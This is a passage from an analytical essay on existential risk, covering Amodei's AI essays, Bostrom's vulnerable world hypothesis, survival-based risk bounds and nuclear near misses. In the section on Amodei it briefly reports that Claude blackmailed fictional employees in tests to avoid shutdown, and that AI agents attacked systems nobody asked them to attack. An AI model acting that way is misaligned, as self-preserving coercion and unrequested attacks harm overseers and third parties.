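One candidate is the time between a credible warning and effective action, which researchers could compare with the time a danger allows. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to limit those gases. Thirteen years was fast enough for ozone but might be too slow for another danger. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this comparison for AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He writes that in the several years the US Congress can take to act, AI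 can go from a toy to a technology that transforms the world.

Measured this way, a gap can open without anybody becoming less wise, because a new technology may give less warning than the last one. One weakness of the measure is that it rewards speed, so a government that rushed through a useless law would score well.

The three most popular counterexamples to the claim that restraint lags behind power are the ozone treaty, smallpox eradication and nuclear arms control. The ozone treaty is the best evidence against Jonas's pessimism about foresight, since chemists predicted the damage about a decade before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and nearly all production of the worst chemicals has ended. But the treaty demanded little sacrifice. A few companies made most of the gases, substitutes were within reach, and the US government estimated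 that the treaty's benefits to Americans far exceeded its costs. Even the selfish voters Persson and Savulescu describe could have supported it to reduce their own risk of skin cancer.

Smallpox eradication succeeded during the Cold War because the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it. It was also cheap, and it let rich countries stop vaccinating their own people. The Soviet Union donated much of the vaccine while secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, and it continued the weapons work after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

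Arms control is harder for the pessimists to explain, because states gave up weapons they valued. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, and no government has used one in war since 1945. However, the deepest cuts came when the superpowers' rivalry eased, and the remaining warheads could still kill an enormous number of people.

In all three cases, a small number of governments or companies controlled the dangerous thing or had selfish reasons to cooperate. Inspectors can also find a missile silo more easily than a small laboratory. So restraint does not always grow slowly, but the claim that it does is more plausible for technologies that are cheap, profitable and easy to hide.

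### Humanity as an adolescent

Ord likens humanity to a sixteen-year-old. The species has existed for about 200,000 years, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million, the same proportion as sixteen years in a life of eighty. He also attributes virtues and vices, such as patience and imprudence, to humanity as a whole.

Comparing humanity to a teenager implies some optimism that nobody has argued for. Teenagers usually become more careful as their brains mature, and adults limit the damage in the meantime. Humanity has no such guardians and no known timetable for maturing, so the comparison doesn't show that its wisdom will ever catch up with its power.

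Humanity also differs from a teenager, who suffers from his own mistakes and can learn from them, because among billions of people those who take a risk are often not the ones who bear it. Ord's public-goods problem could not arise for a single agent, who would weigh the total harms against the total benefits. Humanity could therefore act recklessly even if all eight billion people were sensible adults. But a few good institutions can make people act more wisely than they would alone. Some critics also object that calling humanity immature spreads the blame to people who never built anything dangerous.

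### Amodei's version of the argument

Amodei applied the idea to AI in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He took the image from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived "this technological adolescence without destroying yourself". He also borrowed Sagan's picture of many worlds facing the same test. In Amodei's version, a species that survives industrialisation and nuclear weapons then meets "the hardest and final challenge" when it builds machines that think, though he does not explain why nothing harder could follow.

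He is much more specific than Sagan about timing. He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and he defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. The dangers he lists are AI systems that turn against people, terrorists who use AI to kill, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. Some of these could be existential catastrophes, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, but mass unemployment by itself would not be.

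Amodei's main contribution to the older argument is about who gains the power. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a promising career, and such people rarely want to commit mass murder. Amodei fears that AI will give the same ability to angry loners who lack the discipline to acquire it on their own. This would increase both the number of people able to cause a catastrophe and the average chance that each of them would try.

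He also considers AI, which may not stay under human control. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, an AI system can act as if it has goals. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees after learning that it was about to be shut down. If more capable systems behaved like this outside the laboratory, having wise owners would not be enough to make them safe.

Amodei's "trap" is closer to Ord's account than to Persson and Savulescu's. AI offers so much money and military power that companies and governments find it very hard to accept any limits, even when they understand the danger. In January he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He preferred to deny those countries advanced chips, which would give democracies a few years to be more careful. He also saw that more restraint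 is not always safer, because slowing down could help a dictatorship win the race, and surveillance strict enough to stop every terrorist could itself become tyranny.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found most of the essay's warnings familiar and its proposed remedies more newsworthy. He thought the essay was sincere but also worked as marketing, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI, liked much of the essay but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* accused Amodei of caricaturing those who think catastrophe likely and of asking for too little. He also pointed out that a "country of geniuses" would quickly build something far more capable than itself, so the essay understated how much power was coming.

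Amodei soon moved towards his critics. By June he wanted binding safety tests for the most advanced models, modelled on aircraft regulation. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees, and Amodei called on companies and governments to coordinate the rest.

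Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably. This is some evidence that attitudes to restraint can change within months, although praising a proposal is much easier than obeying it. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on a plan from the company that was winning the race. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, though Karpf would leave far fewer of those choices to the builders. Amodei also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

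## Bostrom's argument that some inventions destroy civilisation by default

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial inventions, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck, since nobody has been particularly careful about what to invent. People also cannot put a ball back, meaning they cannot uninvent a technology. Schell made this point about nuclear physics, and the urn comparison extends it to every field.

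Even after a long run of harmless draws, the risk over many future draws can be high. Suppose humanity has drawn 1,000 important inventions without a black ball, and that every possible share of black balls seemed equally likely at the start. The chance that the next draw is black is then only about 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 is black is about 50 percent. This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats all inventions as equally risky, which they surely aren't.

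### Easy nukes

In his main example, Bostrom imagines that the laws of physics made nuclear bombs easy to build. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed to read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass.

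Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Even if he and Einstein had convinced President Roosevelt to close every university physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason and told their friends, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently.

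After the first few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, using informers, police raids and executions on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. The danger returns as soon as survivors relearn how to make glass and electricity.

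The example suggests that humanity has survived since 1945 partly because uranium is hard to enrich, and not only because of treaties or deterrence. It is not evidence that any real discovery will be as easy to misuse as the hypothetical one.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which describes today's world, has three features:

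- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, even ones that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate on global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

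None of this requires people to be less wise than they were in the past, or than they could reasonably be. Ord might describe weak institutions as a lack of wisdom, but the danger in the easy nukes case would remain even if almost everybody were kind and sensible.

By "devastation" Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15 percent is about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of population is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Humanity could recover from such a disaster, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. Bostrom mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe, but he uses the lower threshold because he thinks a disaster much smaller than extinction could justify drastic prevention.

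The hypothesis does not imply that anyone has already invented such a technology, or that civilisation is doomed. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Under the hypothesis, a black ball might come in ten years or in a thousand, so someone who accepts it needs a further argument to conclude that this century is unusually dangerous.

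### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about. A technology that does more damage per use can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend a year making a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

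In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines that some technology had made submarines easy to track, and that missile launches had also been hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed, and each government would have had a reason to attack just from fear that the other was about to do so.

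A Type-2b vulnerability can arise from the combined actions of many people, none of whom needs to be powerful. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the emissions that lead to about 3°C of warming might have led to 15 or 20°C. No single driver or factory would have made a noticeable difference, but all of them would have had an incentive to keep emitting.

The last kind, Type-0, is an accident that nobody foresees. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the 1954 Bikini test, whose fallout reached the Japanese fishermen, scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium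 in the bomb would not contribute. Manhattan Project scientists had been right on a more important question when they concluded that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

### How wider access raises the risk

The arithmetic behind Rees's worry about small groups also shows why Type-1 vulnerabilities are so hard to avoid. If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the annual risk is

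1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table sets *p* at one in a million.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Annual risk | Risk over a century | Median time until it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 69,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 690 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | more than 99.99% | 7 years |

The people in the bottom row are exactly as benign as those in the top row, and there are simply more of them.

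John Sotos applied this reasoning to biology. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), he noted that so far only the very few people who command large nuclear arsenals or steer the largest economies had the power to end civilisation, and that biotechnology could give it to many more. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one in a million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median lifespan of civilisation would be 3.8 years.

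Both of Sotos's inputs are doubtful. Writing five papers on genetics does not show that someone could make such a plague, and the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption. If both had been right since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had about a one in seven chance of lasting until now.

He also calculates that if 2,755 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying civilisation, its median lifespan is 251 years. If just one of them has a 15 percent chance per year instead, the median falls to 4.2 years. The average person's goodwill therefore matters much less than how dangerous the worst few are.

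### Four possible remedies

The definition of the hypothesis suggests four ways to avoid devastation. People could restrict technology, change the range of human motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern the world well enough to make states cooperate.

Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe in itself. But he favours slowing down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. If the protective technology is impossible, or much harder to develop than the weapon, this approach would only delay the danger.

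He also doubts that changing people's motives, as advocates of moral enhancement want, would do much against Type-1 vulnerabilities. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. Suppose the number is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on up to the number who exist. If there are a million of them, halving the group prevents devastation only when it would take more than 500,000, which on these assumptions is 5 percent of cases. If there are a thousand, the figure is 10 percent.

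That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI software screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output.

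Domestic surveillance would do little to stop two governments from attacking each other, so addressing Type-2a vulnerabilities requires an authority that can make states keep agreements. Some Type-1 vulnerabilities would also require such an authority, since the fatal pathogen could come from a single country that refused to monitor its citizens. Bostrom points out that the superpowers accepted the danger of nuclear war for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament.

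Bostrom argues that if the world waits until a black ball appears, there may be no time to act. A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might explain a week later how anybody could use it to kill millions, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He gives no overall verdict on whether the world should adopt either remedy.

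### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people with both the will and the skill to destroy civilisation are extremely rare. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he multiplies the fraction of people who want to commit mass murder by the fraction of those who could make an effective weapon, the fraction of their plots that succeed, and the fraction of successes that end civilisation instead of causing a disaster from which it recovers.

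Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 wants to commit mass murder, which is 80,000 people worldwide, and that one in 10,000 of them has the skill, which leaves eight. If 1 percent of their plots succeed and 1 percent of those end civilisation, the chance that civilisation ends is less than one in a thousand. But if a new technology gave the skill to one in ten of the 80,000, there would be 8,000 capable plotters and the chance would be about 55 percent. Pinker's argument is therefore good evidence about present technology, but Bostrom's hypothesis is about an invention that would change one of these fractions, as Amodei fears AI will.

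Real plots give some support to both Bostrom and Pinker. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them, so even some organised groups are willing to use such weapons. Neither group built a weapon that could devastate civilisation, which is what Pinker would expect.

In 2017, Pinker also accepted a $400 bet from Rees that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), which they wrote together, they put off settling the bet because Covid-19 might have escaped from a laboratory. Pinker repeated that mishaps, incompetence and defection tend to derail complicated plots, and Rees replied that even one success is too many if the damage spreads worldwide. They later agreed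 to let a forecasting website's question on the origin of Covid decide the bet. Pinker (2024) reported in *Betting men* that he had won, but accepted that this did not resolve the scientific question. The result is little evidence for or against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a death toll a thousand times larger and has no deadline.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were saying that small groups could do more and more damage, but he had yet to see data showing this trend. He added that Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, had found no strong trend either. By one index of lethality per dollar, nuclear weapons were about level with the AK-47 rifle.

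This is a fair reply to the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom's argument, because a single discovery could change the situation without any earlier trend. In the easy nukes case, a graph drawn in 1932 would have shown no sign of the danger.

### Whether defences keep up

Pinker also argues that technology is humanity's best protection. In a newspaper essay adapted from his book, he points out that people, unlike their ancestors, can track asteroids and might be able to deflect one. He cites the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks that with more knowledge, past civilisations could have survived the plagues, conquests and bad weather that destroyed them.

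The asteroid example concerns natural risk, which most writers on the subject agree is low. Terrorists, unlike asteroids, also look for gaps in a defence. But the general point still matters, because Bostrom says that a period of vulnerability ends once people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage. If defences stop a share *d* of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the annual risk falls to 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ᴺ. If a thousand times as many people gain access, defences have to stop 99.9 percent of those attempts to keep the risk where it was.

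Whether they can do so depends on the weapon. Good air filters would work against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has designed yet, whereas a defence against nuclear explosions may never exist. A defence can also come too late. Scientists developed vaccines against Covid-19 within a year, but the virus had already killed a great many people. A society can learn from a first attack that destroys one city, but it may not get the chance if the first attack kills billions. Pinker's optimism is therefore most convincing for dangers that come with small warnings.

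### The risk of lasting tyranny

The most serious objection to Bostrom's remedies is that they could cause an existential catastrophe. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar tension, in which better surveillance could catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but a global government with no rivals, aided by AI, might keep its constitution for an extremely long time.

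The low bar for "devastation" makes this problem worse. Suppose that without surveillance there is a 50 percent chance of devastation this century, and that humanity would recover in 19 cases out of 20. The existential risk is then 2.5 percent. A surveillance system that prevented any devastation but had a 5 percent chance of leading to permanent tyranny would double the existential risk, even though it would probably be worth building for the people alive today.

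Bostrom has two replies. Designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used the system, and could limit what each official sees. A careful system built in calm times might also reduce the risk of tyranny, if governments would otherwise build a harsher one in a panic. The second reply depends on a political prediction that he does not defend in detail. Hanson complained that Bostrom set aside the drawbacks of stronger government as already well known, and argued that anyone looking for new advantages should look just as hard for new drawbacks.

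Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests one such drawback: oppressive surveillance might turn more people against humanity. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens. Even if surveillance doubled the number of people willing to destroy civilisation, a system that stopped 99 percent of attempts would still reduce the number of successes by 98 percent. The effect would matter much more if the system angered people but stopped few attempts.

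Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in computer games, so that researchers could avoid the dangerous branches. This would be valuable if it worked, but terrorists could also use a good map to find those branches.

More targeted measures would avoid most of the risk of tyranny. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. Such measures reduce *N* without surveillance of the whole population. He warns that they would cover only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

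## Risk before and after 1945

Bostrom's hypothesis is about inventions that nobody has made yet. It is easier to test whether existential risk has already risen, because humanity has a record of survival from before and after 1945. But that record covers about 200,000 years before 1945 and only 81 years since.

### The bound on natural risk

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked which rates of natural extinction are compatible with how long humans have already survived. This approach covers all natural hazards, including undiscovered ones that adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would miss. It also works without a count of past human extinctions, which can't be used to estimate the risk because there haven't been any.

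Their calculation assumes a constant annual extinction rate *m*, which fits the fossil record of many kinds of animals fairly well. The probability of surviving for *T* years is then

exp(−*mT*).

If *m* were 1 in 14,000, *mT* would be about 14.3 over 200,000 years, and humanity's chance of surviving this long would have been about 6 in 10 million. The rate was therefore almost certainly lower. If *m* were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10 percent, so a rate above that is unlikely but not absurd. The bounds are tighter if the record starts earlier.

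| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual rate is probably below | Annual rate is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The loosest of these bounds is about 1 in 140 per century, and the tightest is about 1 in 8,700. The tightest is less reliable than it looks because it is based on the survival of a genus, which can outlast several of its species.

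Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared the bounds with evidence that does not depend on human survival. High estimates of extinction rates from the fossil record imply that a typical mammal species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years.

By one estimate, volcanic eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years, which is nearly as often as the loosest bound allows. However, such eruptions need not come close to killing everyone. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

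The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Air travel could make a natural disease more dangerous than it was for hunter-gatherers, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bounds are still useful for risks that may have risen. Anyone who thinks natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was.

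### The anthropic shadow

These bounds might still be too low, because only survivors can look back.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survivors underestimate past danger because they can only observe histories that someone survived. They imagine a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in any million years and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. Across many such worlds, half would have no eruption in that period, and another 5 percent would have one and survive it. Only 1 in 11 of the worlds with survivors would therefore have had an eruption, and survivors who took that as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the event, no survivor would find one in the past, however common it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates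 of such risks based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 1 in 11 but not the conclusion. Worlds where eruptions are common mostly have nobody left in them, so the fact that people have survived for a long time is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. If the true chance per period were 50 percent, the probability of that history would be

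11 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰,

or about 1 in 1,900. If the true chance were 1 in 11, the same calculation gives about 1 in 26. The record therefore favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The 0.1 for surviving the eruption appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the comparison comes out exactly as it would for someone who tossed a coin 11 times and got one head.

Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out everyone on Earth. But once both have studied the same geological record, they know the same facts about eruptions. It would be strange if only Jill could trust the record, when the only relevant difference between them is their identity.

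Part of this argument is disputed because philosophers disagree about how people should reason when the number of people who ever exist depends on the event in question, which is also the problem behind the doomsday argument. On some views, even Jill should not treat eruptions like coin tosses. Thomas replies that people should be able to reason about ordinary chances without first having a theory of how many people a coin toss will bring into existence. This seems right, and it means that survival is better evidence of past safety than Schell and many later writers have assumed.

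The bound on natural risk hardly depends on which side of this dispute is right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the time a species needs to become able to study its own past. If the ability arises through a single lucky step, the corrected bounds stay within a factor of two of the originals, even if that step usually takes billions of years. Humans have a long history, which would be unlikely if extinction were very common, because the few species that became able to study their past before dying out would have done so unusually quickly.

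The correction is severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. The authors find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. On Thomas's analysis, even the small correction is unnecessary.

### What survival since 1945 can show

The same formula gives a much weaker upper limit on risk for the nuclear age. Setting exp(−81*m*) equal to 0.05 gives an annual rate *m* of about 3.7 percent, so 81 years without an existential catastrophe exclude only rates above that at the 95 percent level. A rate of 3.7 percent would make a catastrophe within a century about 97.5 percent likely. By the same standard, 200,000 years of survival exclude any annual rate above 1 in 67,000.

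Survival since 1945 is also weak evidence for choosing between the views that people actually hold. If the risk had been 20 percent per century throughout, humanity would have had an 83 percent chance of surviving this long. If the risk had been negligible, the chance would have been almost 100 percent. Survival therefore favours the lower estimate by only 1.2 to 1, which gives people who already thought 20 percent plausible almost no reason to change their minds. It also gives no support to the 20 percent estimate, because it is slightly more likely if the risk is negligible.

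Newer technologies have an even shorter record. For a technology that has existed for ten years, the method rules out only annual rates above about 30 percent.

### How close the near misses came

Near misses might be evidence about the risk of nuclear war that the absence of war alone does not provide. The cryptographer Martin Hellman compares the years since 1945 to tosses of a coin that has always landed on tails, meaning no nuclear war. That record is less reassuring if the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, as in a near miss.

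The world came most visibly close to nuclear war in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". According to the Harvard Gazette (2007), historians give the same range, though they may be repeating Kennedy's figure, and estimate that such a war would have killed 100 million people.

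Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted him to bomb the missile sites and then invade, but he did not order an invasion. The Harvard Gazette reports that decades later, at reunions with their former opponents, Americans learned that the Soviet forces also had nine tactical nuclear missiles for use against an invasion, and that commanders in the field had the authority to fire them without asking Moscow. This suggests that an invasion would have been more dangerous than it appeared at the time.

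If the Cuban crisis was the only serious danger in 81 years, Kennedy's odds imply an average nuclear war risk of 0.4 to 0.6 percent a year, or 34 to 46 percent per century. If the true odds in 1962 were 1 in 100, the risk per century falls to about 1.2 percent. The estimate for the whole period therefore depends almost entirely on how likely war is judged to have been during the thirteen days of the crisis.

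The most famous incident of the crisis shows how hard such judgements are. On 27 October, American forces were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo. In Nautilus's version, two senior officers wanted to launch the torpedo at an American aircraft carrier, and a third, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed the launch.

The National Security Archive (2022), which has collected documents and testimony on the incident for two decades, gives a more complicated account. The submarine came up at night to charge its batteries, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the tower to find searchlights, low-flying planes and gunfire. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw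 that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

Ketov and the other submariners who described the order did not see the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but when he spoke about it publicly in 1997, he did not mention such an order or his own part in stopping it. He had reasons to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that accounts differ on whether the submarine came close to a launch.

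In 1983, Petrov judged a satellite warning to be false. The uncertainty is about what would have happened if he had reported an attack. He later put the odds that he was right at about 50-50, but he could not launch anything himself. For his report to lead to war, his superiors would have had to believe it and the leadership would have had to order retaliation, all before radar showed that no missiles were coming. If each of these three conditions had a one in five chance of being met, a mistaken report from Petrov would have had a less than 1 percent chance of leading to war.

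Experts draw opposite lessons from such cases. Chatham House, a British policy institute, concluded from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents in *“On the brink”—really?* and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", because the people in charge of the weapons were nearly always careful.

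Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the same events. Petrov's decision looks like luck if most officers in his place would have reported an attack, and like a safeguard that worked if most would have done as he did. Historians can't tell from the records which is true, because only Petrov had to make the decision that night.

The number of incidents does not settle the question either. Baum and colleagues list 59 since the Second World War that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. If each had carried an independent 10 percent chance of war, the world would have had only about a 1 in 500 chance of avoiding one, so most of them cannot have been that close. At 1 percent each, the chance of avoiding war would have been 55 percent. They decline to estimate the overall probability, because that would require agreement on how close each incident came to war.

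The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a more complete list of close calls could help set a lower bound on the risk, since governments still keep some of them secret. This works only if the known cases were in fact close. The risk may also have changed over time. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. If so, an average over the whole period overstates the danger in most years. But a government that took this as proof that it could control any crisis might accept risks that Kennedy would not have. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns against such overconfidence.

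### From nuclear war to extinction

Even if the chance of nuclear war were known, the existential risk would also depend on what the war did to the survivors. Humans live in almost every environment on land. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or reproduce. The blast and fallout from a nuclear war would not do this on their own.

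Nuclear winter might make a nuclear war an existential catastrophe. If the fires in burning cities were intense enough, their soot would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within days or weeks. It could stay there for years and block sunlight, which would cool the Earth and ruin harvests even in countries outside the war. Scientists proposed this only in the 1980s, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have taken it into account during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

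According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), most researchers accept that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cause substantial cooling, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put it there. University scientists tend to think it would, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because nuclear weapons are less useful to a country that would starve after its own successful attack. He may be right about the incentives, but we can't infer from them how high the smoke would rise.

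The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by the US Congress, reviewed the evidence but did not settle the dispute. It described four possible wars, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, but did not estimate the effects of any of them. Many earlier studies had assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries could use today. Basic facts remain uncertain, including how much material in a modern city would burn, whether rubble burns differently from standing buildings, and how much soot rain would remove. These uncertainties compound in later steps of the analysis. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) notes that a United Nations panel is working on its own assessment, which Ross expects in 2027.

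Some modellers have found that even a war with today's smaller arsenals could cool the world as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. Humans survived that ice age with stone tools, which is some reason to think that cold alone would not drive them extinct. But they had thousands of years to adapt, while the cooling after a nuclear war would begin within weeks and affect billions of people who depend on farms and trade.

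A war might also damage the ozone layer, as Schell had feared. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports new modelling in which a relatively small war in the tropics harmed ozone as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon takes the worst outcomes seriously. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he gave at Stanford in October, says that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental changes and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet". That would still be far from extinction. If 99 percent of people died, about 80 million would remain, many more than were alive when farming began. They might never rebuild an advanced civilisation, which would also be an existential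 catastrophe, but climate models can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

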